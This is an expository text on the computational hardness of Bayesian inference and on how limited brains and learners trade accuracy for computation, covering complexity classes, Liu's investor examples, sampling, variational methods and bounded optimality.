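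Knowing that few odours are present at once reduces the number of combinations to consider. With 400 possible odours there are about $10^{120}$ combinations, but only 10.6 million of them contain exactly three odours. With 10,000 possible odours, though, there are still about $8\times10^{17}$ ways to choose five, and the animal would also have to average over the concentrations for each one.

Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues simulated two approximate methods with 40 receptor types and 400 odours. Both reached a reasonable answer within about 100 milliseconds of simulated time. But even when only one odour was present, both consistently reported another as well. People also tend to report absent odours when they smell mixtures. The researchers had no way to compute the exact posterior to compare the methods with, so it is unclear how many false reports came from the approximations and how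 many from real ambiguity in the receptors' activity.

A real animal must also learn how strongly each odour drives each receptor. In *Rapid Bayesian learning in the mammalian olfactory system*, the exact average over those unknown strengths is intractable, so the model uses an approximation for learning too.

### A long sum is not always a hard problem

A sum can have a huge number of terms and still be quick to compute. For example, multiplying out 100 brackets with two numbers in each gives about $10^{30}$ terms, but we can find their total by adding the numbers inside each bracket first and then multiplying the 100 results. A proof that inference is hard has to rule out every shortcut of this kind.

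Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length $n$ of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it never needs more than $Cn^k$ steps, for some fixed numbers $C$ and $k$. The class P contains the problems that some ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Take

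$$(x\text{ or }y)\text{ and }(\text{not }x\text{ or }z)$$

Setting $x$ to false and $y$ to true satisfies the formula, and this is easy to check. Finding a satisfying assignment for a formula with 100 variables may be much harder. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

PP is a larger class, and its standard problem is majority satisfiability (MAJSAT), the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. For the formula above the answer is no, because exactly four of the eight assignments satisfy it. Finding one satisfying assignment is enough to solve SAT, but it gives little information about whether most assignments satisfy the formula.

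Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but the question was still open in late November 2026. The hardness results for inference therefore all depend on unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP.

### Hardness in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every setting of the variables that point to it. If a network has 100 yes-or-no variables with at most two arrows into each, 400 numbers are enough to define the probabilities of all $10^{30}$ combinations.

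Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. We can see why by turning a formula into a network. Each variable of the formula becomes a fair coin, each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a node that computes its result from the nodes pointing to it, and the last node shows whether the whole formula is true. With $n$ variables,

$$P(\text{last node is true})=\frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^n}$$

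Anyone who could compute this probability exactly could count the satisfying assignments, and so answer both SAT and MAJSAT.

Simulating the network 10,000 times and counting how often the last node is true almost always approximates its probability to within 0.02. But this method can't distinguish a probability of $2^{-100}$ from zero. It can also fail badly for a posterior, because if the evidence has a prior probability of one in a billion, only about one simulation in a billion will match it.

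Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a posterior probability is also NP-hard, even to within any fixed error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5 without any calculation, so there is probably no fast method that can guarantee much better accuracy than that on every network.

A fast method whose error was always below 0.5 could be used to solve SAT quickly. Given a formula, we use the method to estimate the probability that the first variable is true, conditional on the formula being true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability is above zero, so a satisfiable formula must have a satisfying assignment in which the first variable is true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the real probability is below one, so a satisfiable formula must have a satisfying assignment in which the first variable is false. We fix the variable to that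 value and repeat the process for the next one. After 100 steps, a formula with 100 variables has one candidate assignment left, which is easy to check.

A reasoner may not even be able to check that its own probabilities are consistent. Suppose a doctor has one rule for the probabilities of symptoms given diseases and another for the probabilities of diseases given symptoms. With 20 symptoms, 20 diseases and no zero probabilities, directly confirming that a single distribution agrees with both rules takes about a trillion comparisons. Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, proves that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can do this check for all rules that have a compact description, including those that neural networks compute. One failed comparison proves that two rules conflict, but finding it can be hard.

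### Knowing how a signal arises without knowing its probability

Inference can be hard in a network with hundreds of variables. The economist Liu (2026) shows in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that it can also be hard in a small decision with two possible signals.

Liu's agent knows exactly how signals arise but has no table of their probabilities. An investor, for example, may understand how a firm's condition, its bookkeeping, its managers' choices and its audit together produce a published report. Formally, the agent receives the description of a circuit that takes the true state $\theta$ and a string of $k$ random bits $R$, and produces a signal $q(\theta;R)$. The likelihood of a signal $s$ is the share of random strings that produce it:

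$$q(s\mid\theta)=\frac{\text{number of strings }R\text{ with }q(\theta;R)=s}{2^k}$$

The agent can easily simulate one signal by flipping $k$ coins and running the circuit, but computing a likelihood directly means checking all $2^k$ strings. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, some distributions are easy to sample from but have probabilities that are hard to compute.

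Suppose the firm is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the investor has three options with these payoffs:

| Action | Firm is sound | Firm is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Buy shares | 10 | 2 |
| Keep the money in the bank | 6 | 6 |
| Bet against the firm | 2 | 8 |

Liu proves that if P differs from PP, a polynomial-time method for always choosing the best action exists only when one action is best in every state. No action is best in every state here, so no such method exists unless P equals PP.

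The proof hides a MAJSAT question in the report. Take any formula and let the circuit try a random assignment. If the assignment makes the formula false, the circuit marks the report with a star with probability 3/8 for a sound firm and 5/8 for an unsound one. If it makes the formula true, the two probabilities are swapped. Let $z$ be the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. After a starred report, Bayes' rule gives

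$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{star})=\tfrac38(1-z)+\tfrac58z=\tfrac38+\tfrac z4$$

Buying is better than keeping the money in the bank when this probability is above one half, which happens exactly when $z$ is above one half. Betting against the firm is never best in this range. The choice of an investor who always acts optimally therefore reveals whether most assignments satisfy the formula. Liu modifies the formula slightly to prevent exact ties.

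This result needn't worry a practical investor, because the choice is hard to compute only when a wrong choice loses very little. If $z$ were 0.6, testing a few hundred random assignments would usually show that buying is best. If the formula has 100 variables and is satisfied by just one more than half of its assignments, the investor has almost no chance of discovering by sampling that buying is best, but choosing the bank loses only about $2\times10^{-30}$.

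### Good enough after every signal

Liu next considers an agent who wants only a fraction $c$ of the best expected payoff, but wants it after every possible signal. The bank always pays 6, which is at least 60 per cent of the best payoff in either state. If P differs from NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee more than that. In general the threshold is

$$\gamma=\max_a\min_\theta\frac{u(a,\theta)}{\max_b u(b,\theta)}$$

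where $u(a,\theta)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in state $\theta$. This is the best guarantee available to someone who never looks at the signal.

The proof uses two formulas, A and B. The circuit tries a random assignment and stars the report if the firm is sound and the assignment satisfies A, or if the firm is unsound and the assignment satisfies B. If B is satisfiable and A is not, a star means the firm is unsound, and buying earns only 2 out of a possible 8. So if a method that guarantees more than 60 per cent buys after a star, B can't be the only satisfiable formula, and we can safely discard B. Similarly, if the method chooses the bank or bets against the firm, we can discard A, because those actions earn at most 6 out of a possible 10 when the firm is sound.

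To solve SAT, we make two copies of the formula, with the first variable set to true in one and false in the other. We discard one copy and repeat with the next variable, so a formula with 100 variables requires only 100 choices.

Mistakes can now cause large losses, but in the hard cases they are also extremely rare. Random guessing soon finds an assignment that satisfies the formula if many do. Guessing fails if only one in $10^{30}$ does, but then the starred report almost never appears.

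An investor who randomises can do slightly better without reading the report. Buying with probability 1/6 and otherwise using the bank earns, in expectation, two thirds of the best payoff in either state. Liu shows that doing better than the best such lottery is again intractable if NP differs from RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some fast randomised method never answers "yes" wrongly and finds a true "yes" at least half the time.

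### Good enough on average

A more practical aim is to do well on average over all reports. Always using the bank earns 6. An investor who always knew the firm's condition would earn 9 on average, so this strategy earns at least two thirds of what the best use of any report could earn. Liu proves that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger fraction for every circuit. This holds for deterministic methods and for randomised methods that meet the target with any fixed positive probability.

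The proof assumes that BPP differs from SZK, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. BPP contains the problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error. The hardest problems in SZK (statistical zero knowledge) include deciding whether two circuits produce very different or nearly identical random outputs. Most computer scientists accept the assumption because the security of several cryptographic systems depends on problems in SZK being hard.

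This becomes an investment problem if one circuit generates the reports of sound firms and the other generates those of unsound firms. If the circuits' outputs are very different, the reports almost reveal the firm's condition, and a method that guarantees 70 per cent of the best payoff earns about 6.3. If the outputs are nearly identical, no method can earn much more than 6. Testing the method on a few thousand simulated firms would therefore show whether the outputs are very different or nearly identical.

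A proof that P equals NP would remove the basis for Liu's results on approximation, but exact choice could still be intractable because PP may contain problems harder than any in NP.

The proof for average payoffs uses circuits with exponentially many possible reports. If the number of possible signals $K$ is small, the agent can do well by simulation. It runs the circuit $N$ times for each state, counts how often each signal appears, and treats these frequencies as the likelihoods. To reach a fraction $c$ of the best average payoff with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that $N$ is at least a constant times

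$$\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{(1-c)^2}$$

For an investor with two possible reports, Liu's exact bound gives about 8,300 simulations per state to reach 95 per cent of the best average payoff with 99 per cent confidence. A thousand possible reports would take about 1.2 million simulations, and $2^{100}$ possible reports would take too many to run.

The method succeeds with two reports because it is allowed to make errors that have little effect on the average result. It can choose wrongly when two actions are almost equally good, or after a report so rare that it never came up in the simulations. Liu conjectures that a deterministic method could also do well on average when there are few signals, but this is still an open question.

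The simulation method does not use the circuit's internal structure. Liu suggests that, in the worst case, knowing the whole process may be no more useful than being able to run it.

### Can brains get by with approximation?

Many cognitive scientists accept that exact inference is intractable but assume that brains can approximate it efficiently. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this assumption is often provably false. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, the combination of hypotheses with the highest posterior probability. A doctor does something similar when looking for the set of diseases that best explains a patient's symptoms.

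Finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest. Even finding an explanation with a probability of at least $q$ is NP-hard, for any $q$ between 0 and 1.

Kwisthout and colleagues agree that brains probably use approximate methods, and that modellers' approximate programs often run fast and perform well. But these programs do so only on some inputs, while the theories they are meant to support usually cover many more.

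NP-hardness applies to any procedure for getting from inputs to the Bayesian answer, so an unconscious process does not avoid it. This bears on the reply from defenders of Bayesian models that people only behave as if they were doing the calculation, just as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) examines several versions of this reply.

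Evolution could not have stored an answer for every input in advance, because a thousand receptors that are each on or off have about $10^{301}$ possible patterns. People also understand sentences and scenes that neither they nor their ancestors ever encountered.

People may use heuristics that usually give nearly the right answer. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a theory of what people compute should then describe the heuristic, because the heuristic's predictions will differ from those of Bayes' rule on infinitely many inputs. This is a good objection to Bayes' rule as a description of what the brain computes. It is a weaker objection to the ideal observers of perception research, which are benchmarks and needn't describe anything in the observer's head.

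### Models that are easy to invert

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a single method that is fast for every model, but fast methods that exploit the structure of particular models may still exist.

Suppose someone tries to infer the weather on each of 100 days from a record of whether a neighbour carried an umbrella. Each day is either wet or dry, and the weather $x_t$ on day $t$ depends directly only on the day before. The 100 days have $10^{30}$ possible histories, but the sum over them can proceed one day at a time. Let $y_t$ be the umbrella record on day $t$, and start with $m_1(x_1)=p(x_1)$. Then

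$$m_{t+1}(x_{t+1})=\sum_{x_t}p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t)\,p(y_t\mid x_t)\,m_t(x_t)$$

Each step adds two terms for each of two possible values, so the whole calculation takes about 400 terms. This saves work in the same way as adding up the numbers inside each bracket before multiplying.

The trick works well when a network has low treewidth. Treewidth measures how many variables the calculation must handle together, even if it removes them in the best order. A chain of days has a treewidth of 1. A square grid of pixels, each linked to its neighbours, has a treewidth equal to the number of pixels along one side. If each pixel has two possible values, a 10-by-10 grid needs roughly 200,000 terms and a 100-by-100 grid needs more than $10^{30}$, even though no pixel has more than four neighbours.

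Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, describes exact inference as tractable when both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are limited. Less is known about when approximate inference is tractable. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) reports that finding the most probable explanation stays hard under various restrictions on the network's shape, so having few connections isn't enough in general to make inference tractable.

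Other kinds of structure also make exact inference easier. If all the variables are Gaussian and depend on each other linearly, exact inference needs only standard matrix calculations, and the number of operations grows roughly as the cube of the number of variables. A thousand variables take about a billion operations, or around a second on an ordinary computer.

Van Rooij and colleagues recommend that cognitive scientists look for such structure in the situations people normally face. A Bayesian theory that is intractable in general may still be tractable for normal inputs. Researchers who propose such a theory should state which inputs are normal, check whether inference is tractable for those, and revise the theory if it isn't.

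### What hardness implies for a brain or a machine

The hardness results describe how the required time grows as problems get larger, but a particular brain or computer only faces problems of limited size. A computer can sum exactly over every combination of 30 odours in about a second. Conversely, a polynomial-time method whose running time grows as $n^{10}$ would need $10^{20}$ steps for an input of length 100, which is too many for a brain.

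Even so, the results limit theories of the brain. In *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012) apply them to predictive coding, the theory that each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and uses the errors to revise its estimate of the causes. They argue that predictive coding, which some researchers had presented as a tractable form of Bayesian inference, can't be both Bayesian and tractable unless the brain's causal models are restricted, and that the theory doesn't yet specify the restriction.

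Models simple enough to make inference easy might not be enough for understanding other people. For example, whether a man with a scalpel intends to heal or to harm may depend on where he is, his mood and the patient's health, all of which can affect one another. Blokpoel and colleagues therefore expect the brain's models to be complex, but not arbitrarily so. We need experiments to find out whether the brain has such models, because we can't infer this from the hardness results.

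They also don't measure how much accuracy a limited reasoner loses. Beck and colleagues cite Cooper's theorem to support their view that complex tasks lead to large losses. They suggest that this is why the eye has poor optics, since better optics would add little if most of the loss comes from inference. The theorem supports the claim that a brain can't do exact inference for arbitrary models, but it gives no reason to expect large losses on ordinary scenes, because the difficult cases may be rare or, as with the investor's near-ties, may hardly affect the outcome.

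Worst cases matter more when someone else chooses the problem. A firm that wanted to hide its condition could try to make its reports hard to interpret, even for investors who know exactly how it produces them. Liu raises this possibility but hasn't shown that a firm could make its reports harder to interpret without changing how likely each report is in each state.

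## What should a learner give up when computation is limited?

A learner without enough computation for exact inference can use a simpler model, read only part of the data, or stop calculating before it reaches the exact answer. Each option saves time but usually adds error, so the learner has to work out where extra computation would reduce the error most.

### Three sources of error

In 2008, Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divided a learner's excess error into parts that correspond to these economies. Let $L(f)$ be the average loss of a prediction rule $f$ on new cases, and let $f^*$ be the best possible rule. The best rule in the family that the learner considers is $f_F$, and the rule in that family that best fits the $n$ training examples is $f_n$. If the learner stops early with the rule $\tilde f$, then

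$$L(\tilde f)-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(f_F)-L(f^*)}_{\text{restricted model}}+\underbrace{L(f_n)-L(f_F)}_{\text{finite data}}+\underbrace{L(\tilde f)-L(f_n)}_{\text{unfinished computation}}$$

A richer family of rules reduces the error from restricting the model, but it takes longer to search and usually increases the error from finite data, because more rules can fit the examples by chance. More examples reduce the error from finite data but take longer to process.

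A learner with little data and plenty of time can finish the calculation. When time is scarce, it may do better to stop early and use the time saved to process more examples, because $f_n$ is only an estimate of $f_F$ and there is little benefit in computing it very precisely.

Bottou and Bousquet illustrate this with two ways of fitting a rule. Gradient descent reads all the examples before each small improvement, while stochastic gradient descent makes a rough improvement after every example. With a million examples, the stochastic method makes about a million rough improvements in the time gradient descent takes to make one careful improvement.

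A method that is among the worst for optimising can be the best for learning, where the aim is a low error on new cases. On a fixed set of examples, making the remaining gap to the optimum ten times smaller takes the stochastic method about ten times as many steps, whereas gradient descent needs only a fixed number of extra steps. But suppose that halving the error on new cases takes four times as many examples. Bottou and Bousquet's bounds then imply that gradient descent needs more than four times as long. The stochastic method needs only about twice as long, because it can reach the required accuracy without reading every example.

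These are upper bounds for large problems with well-behaved losses and a fixed family of rules. They don't show how rich a learner's model should be.

### A simple model or a rough calculation?

When the hunter who locates a bird by eye and ear gives the two senses the right weights, the posterior has a variance of 3.2. If the hunter can't compute the posterior mean and instead averages $k$ independent random draws from the posterior, the average squared error increases by $3.2/k$. The hunter could instead calculate exactly with a simpler model, such as one that ignores the ear or one that treats both senses as equally reliable.

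| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Right model, exact | 3.2 |
| Eye alone, exact | 4.0 |
| Equal weights, exact | 5.0 |
| Right model, 1 draw | 6.4 |
| Right model, 2 draws | 4.8 |
| Right model, 10 draws | 3.5 |

With only one draw, the right model does worse than either simple model. Two draws are enough for it to beat the model that uses equal weights, and five to beat the model that uses the eye alone. More time doesn't improve the simple models, because their calculations are already finished.

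The comparison assumes that the hunter already knows how noisy each sense is. A model with more quantities to learn also needs more experience, so a hunter with little experience may do better using sight alone.

### Sampling

Sampling replaces the posterior with a limited number of random draws from it. If 530 of 1,000 draws contain coffee, the estimated probability of coffee is 53 per cent.

Drawing from a posterior that nobody can compute sounds impossible, but the physicist Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published a way of doing it in 1953. The sampler starts with some combination of causes $s$ and proposes a small random change to $s'$. It accepts the change with probability

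$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x\mid s')\,p(s')}{p(x\mid s)\,p(s)}\right\}$$

and otherwise stays where it is. The denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for both combinations, so it cancels. If the sampler can reach every possible combination and is as likely to propose a change as its reverse, it visits each combination in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run.

The typical error in sampling is random scatter. With $k$ independent draws, the estimate of a probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. When $p$ is near one half, this is about 5 percentage points with 100 draws and 0.5 with 10,000.

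Successive draws from a Metropolis sampler resemble each other, so they contain less information than independent draws, and they can be badly misleading. Suppose a receptor fires only when coffee or toast is present, each with a prior probability of one in a thousand. When it fires, the two are equally good explanations. A sampler that adds or removes one odour at a time can get from coffee to toast only by passing through both at once, which is about a thousand times less probable than either alone. The switch takes about 4,000 steps on average, so a run of a few hundred steps would usually contain only one of the explanations, with no sign of the other.

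### Variational approximation

Variational methods treat Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem, as Bissiri and colleagues do, but search only a family of simple distributions $q$. This is equivalent to minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid x)\big)$$

A common choice is the family of distributions that treat all the causes as independent. Specifying such a distribution over 100 odours takes 100 numbers instead of $10^{30}$.

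This choice typically leads to overconfidence. In the earlier example with prior probabilities of 10 per cent, coffee and toast should each get 53 per cent after the receptor fires. But an independent distribution that leaves both odours uncertain gives some probability to neither being present, which the evidence rules out, so the divergence is infinite. The method must therefore make one odour certain, and its best answer is 100 per cent for one and 10 per cent for the other. More computing time doesn't help, because no independent distribution has a lower divergence.

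The error is milder for Gaussian posteriors. If two quantities have a correlation of 0.9, the best approximation that treats them as independent gets both means right, but its standard deviations are 44 per cent of the correct ones.

A sampler's errors vary from run to run and shrink as it runs longer, but a variational method's errors remain until someone enlarges the family of distributions it chooses from. In an experiment with repeated trials, a person who used a sampler would appear to have internal noise, while a person who used a variational method would appear to have a wrong model.

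### How many samples are worth the time?

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done?* that someone who has to make many choices may do best with very few samples, although statisticians often use hundreds or thousands.

Suppose the posterior gives one of two options a probability $p=0.9$ of being correct. The chooser draws $k$ samples and picks the option that most of them favour. If $q$ is the chance that the majority favours the more probable option, the chooser is right with probability

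$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

With three samples, $q=0.9^3+3\times0.9^2\times0.1=0.972$, so the chooser is right 87.8 per cent of the time. Suppose acting takes 10 units of time and each sample takes 1.

| Samples | Right choices | Time per choice | Right choices per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 0.0500 |
| 1 | 82% | 11 | 0.0745 |
| 3 | 87.8% | 13 | 0.0675 |
| 5 | 89.3% | 15 | 0.0595 |

Even with the full posterior, a learner would choose correctly only 90 per cent of the time, so most of the benefit comes from the first sample. Taking one sample also gives the most correct choices per unit of time.

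A chooser usually doesn't know $p$ in advance. If every value of $p$ is equally likely, one sample gives an average accuracy of 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 75 per cent for the full posterior. Vul and colleagues also considered choosers who stop sampling once the evidence is clear enough. With the best stopping thresholds, these choosers used about as many samples on average as those who fixed the number in advance.

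The best number of samples rises when acting takes longer or when mistakes lose more. If acting took 100 units of time in the example, three samples would narrowly beat five, and both would beat one. Now suppose acting takes 10 units again, but a right choice earns 1 and a wrong one loses 5. With one sample, the chooser loses 0.08 per choice on average, and five samples give the highest return. Vul and colleagues restrict their argument to choices in which a wrong answer loses no more than a right one earns.

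There is also evidence that people sample from the posterior. In one experiment, people predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the median of the correct posterior, but individual answers were spread out much like the posterior itself, as we would expect if each person imagined one or a few cakes and based their answer on those. Differences in baking experience could also produce a spread, but other studies found that when the same person guessed twice, the errors were partly independent.

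Deciding from a single sample can't explain everything people do. It amounts to probability matching, which the courtyard experiment ruled out. A single sample also gives no information about how confident to be, so it is of little use for deciding when to pass.

### Trading data for time

A fast learner may need more data than a learner with unlimited time. A standard example is sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a few variables that share a common influence. Suppose 20 of 1,000 genes share a weak influence. A learner with unlimited time can test all $3\times10^{41}$ sets of 20 genes, and the number of tissue samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of genes that share the influence. For standard fast methods, the number of samples grows roughly with the square of that number.

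Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet argued in 2013 that fast methods can't do much better if a problem called planted clique is hard. In this problem, someone hides a group of people who all know each other in a network where every other pair has an even chance of knowing each other. In a network of a million people, an exhaustive search can find a hidden group of just over 40. Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov published a fast method in 1998 that needs a group of about 1,000, the square root of the network's size. The planted clique conjecture is that no fast method can find groups much smaller than this square root.

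The conjecture is still unproved, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. The conjecture is the stronger claim, because random networks could be easy even if the worst ones are hard.

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, derive a trade-off from worst-case hardness alone. They build a learning problem around a logical formula with $n$ variables. Each useful example gives the formula and one digit of its encoded solution. The code is redundant enough that anyone who knows most of the digits can work out the rest.

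A learner with unlimited computation needs only one useful example, because it can solve the formula and predict every other digit. A fast learner can instead wait until it has seen most of the digits, which takes a number of examples proportional to $n$.

A fast learner that needed far fewer examples could solve hard formulas. Someone with an unsolved formula could write out a few examples without their answers, then run the learner on every possible set of answers. Twenty examples have about a million possible sets of yes-or-no answers. From the correct set, the learner would produce predictions that decode to a solution, which is easy to check.

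If P differs from NP, a learner whose number of examples grows only as the logarithm of $n$ must therefore take more than polynomial time. A stronger assumption, the randomised exponential time hypothesis, says that even randomised algorithms need exponential time to solve such formulas. Under this assumption, the learner still needs exponential time when its number of examples is a certain fraction of $n$, but it can learn quickly with a constant multiple of that many.

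The problem is artificial because its examples gradually reveal the answer to a puzzle. It proves that extra data can replace a lot of computation in some problems, but it doesn't show how common such problems are. Data about genes don't contain an encoded solution, so the case for a trade-off there still depends on the planted clique conjecture.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

These trade-offs lead back to bounded optimality, which judges a limited reasoner by the program it runs. If $\mathcal L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l,M,\mathbf E)$ is the expected performance of program $l$ in the environments $\mathbf E$, then *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a bounded-optimal program as

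$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf E)$$

The paper considers a machine that sorts letters by reading their addresses. It has a quick reader, which takes 1 second and is right 70 per cent of the time, and a careful one, which takes 4 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. If the next letter always arrives after 3 seconds, the best program uses the quick reader. Suppose instead that there is no deadline, but a correctly sorted letter scores 1 point and each second spent reading subtracts 0.05. The careful reader is then better, averaging 0.70 points per letter against 0.65. If each second subtracts 0.1, the quick reader scores higher, at 0.60 against 0.50. The paper proves that with a known deadline or a fixed penalty per second, a single procedure is always enough.

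When the deadline is uncertain, using both readers can work better than using either alone. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds, and the machine must then sort the current letter using its best answer so far. The quick reader alone sorts 63 per cent of letters correctly, and the careful one alone sorts 54 per cent. Running the quick reader first and then the careful one sorts 73 per cent correctly.

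Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people to explain cognitive biases without giving up the idea that the mind is well adapted to its tasks. They derive a person's strategy from the task and the limits of the mind. One earlier approach explained biases by listing heuristics, but the list grew so long that it was hard to predict which one someone would use.

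*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) states the criterion as a formula. The value of using a strategy $h$ in an environment $E$ with a brain $B$ is

$$\mathrm{RR}(h,E,B)=\mathbb E[\text{utility of the result}]-\mathbb E[\text{cost of time and other resources}]$$

A resource-rational strategy has the highest value among those the brain can carry out. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes this as applying rationality at a higher level, to the choice of how to use cognitive resources.

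### Paying for beliefs

The costs need not be measured in time. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021), in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, suppose that some beliefs cost more than others to hold. After each observation, their learner replaces the Bayesian posterior $P$ with the distribution $\hat P$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)+\lambda\,C[\hat P]$$

where $C$ is the cost of the belief and $\lambda$ is how much that cost matters.

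They first assume that more precise beliefs use more resources, perhaps neurons or neural activity. The solution is then the Bayesian posterior raised to the power $1/(1+\lambda)$. This resembles a learning rate below one, but the power applies to the prior as well as the likelihood, so the learner gradually forgets old data. With $\lambda=0.1$, a long series of coin tosses counts as only about 10 tosses. If the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the learner's estimate averages about 83 per cent and keeps fluctuating with recent tosses.

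A learner can also be penalized for believing that the world is unpredictable, which makes it exaggerate a coin's bias. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of this penalty. With $\lambda=0.5$ and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the learner's estimate settles at about 68 per cent. Above $\lambda=1$, the learner never accepts that a fair coin is fair. At $\lambda=1.5$, it believes that the fair coin's probability of heads is either about 84 or about 16 per cent, and it switches between the two whenever the lead passes from heads to tails or back.

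Prat-Carrabin and colleagues don't claim that people follow either rule. They present the trade-off as one possible ingredient in explanations of bias.

### Can costs explain any behaviour?

The two penalties predict opposite errors. A psychologist who found that people underestimate a coin's bias could explain it by a penalty on precision, and one who found that people overestimate it could explain it by a penalty on unpredictability. If researchers choose the penalty after seeing the behaviour, they can explain either error, so the theory can't be falsified.

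*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) models agents as simple machines with a limited number of internal states, and concedes that it is easy to make an agent choose a machine of any given size by setting the right penalty for states. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) compares agents with the same preferences and starting beliefs but different cost functions. Their choice probabilities follow different paths as their resources grow, so the form of the cost function matters as well as its size.

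Researchers can test the theory by measuring the costs separately or changing them. For example, Vul and colleagues' argument predicts that people will draw more samples when acting takes longer, and researchers can control how long acting takes.

In an experiment by Jiwon Yeon and Dobromir Rahnev, people briefly saw an array of circles in four colours and chose the most common colour from two or four options. Their choices best fitted a model that kept only the most likely colour. But the most common colour was always one of the options, so people had little reason to remember the others. In *Beyond Suboptimality*, Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) changed the demands of this task.

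Lee and colleagues added questions about the less common colours and ran three experiments with 30 people each. With 16 circles of one colour and 11 of each of the others, no model fitted clearly better than the rest. With 20, 17, 9 and 3 circles, remembering the two most common colours was enough to answer nearly every question, and a model that did so fitted best. The last experiment used 23, 19, 6 and 1 circles, and half of the questions were about the two rarest colours. A model that kept information about all four colours fitted far better than the others.

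This is good evidence that people can keep more information than the earlier experiment suggested, but weaker evidence that people in that experiment discarded information to save effort. The experiments used different people, numbers of circles and questions, and Lee and colleagues didn't measure how much effort any strategy takes. Some of the change may be because the displays made the models easier to tell apart.

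### Who works out the best trade-off?

Finding the best use of limited computation also takes computation. A chess player who spends too long choosing which moves to analyse will have too little time to analyse them. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* objects on these grounds to theories that require an agent to optimise its own deliberation for every decision, because optimising the deliberation is often harder than solving the original problem.

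Bounded optimality avoids the regress by letting a designer choose the program in advance. But the computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that this design problem is itself intractable, so it will usually be impossible to prove that an agent is bounded-optimal. The designer must also decide which problems the agent should expect, and it isn't obvious how. For example, a letter sorter tuned for typed addresses may be poor at reading handwriting.

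*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) offers another reply, that an agent can behave as if it were weighing trade-offs without doing so. Someone who always stops after one sample needn't have calculated that one is best, because evolution or practice could have produced the habit.

Evolution and practice might give an agent a good strategy, but they are limited searches too, so they don't explain why it would have the best one. Liu asks separately which departure from Bayes' rule is best and whether any efficient procedure can carry it out. A theory of resource-rational behaviour needs answers to both questions. Claiming that people use a good strategy is safer than claiming that they use the optimal one, and researchers can test the weaker claim against specific alternatives.

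### Does the mind approximate Bayes?

The philosopher Arnon Levy doubts that limited strategies like these approximate Bayesian inference at all. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* discusses a model of how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. In the model, people mentally simulate the tower with roughly Newtonian physics, but only a few times. Its developers estimated that people's answers fit three to seven simulations.

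Levy argues that a method normally counts as an approximation because someone deliberately uses it as a substitute that takes less computation, or because it comes very close to the right answer. A physicist's simulation meets both conditions, since the physicist chooses it and runs it many times. The mind runs only a few simulations, which typically meet neither condition and can lead to clear fallacies. In one experiment, people judged it more likely that a tower would fall in a particular way than that it would fall at all. Other researchers suggested that this happens because people simulate only part of the scene.

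In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) considers three possible meanings of the claim that the mind approximates Bayes and finds problems with each. If Levy is right, there is less reason to start with the ideal calculation and then look for a mental process that comes close to it.

The sampling example supports part of this argument by showing that a few samples can approximate Bayesian choices well but Bayesian beliefs very poorly. With one sample, the learner chooses correctly 82 per cent of the time, close to the ideal 90. But if it uses that sample to estimate the probability, the estimate is either 0 or 100 per cent, when the correct figure is 90.

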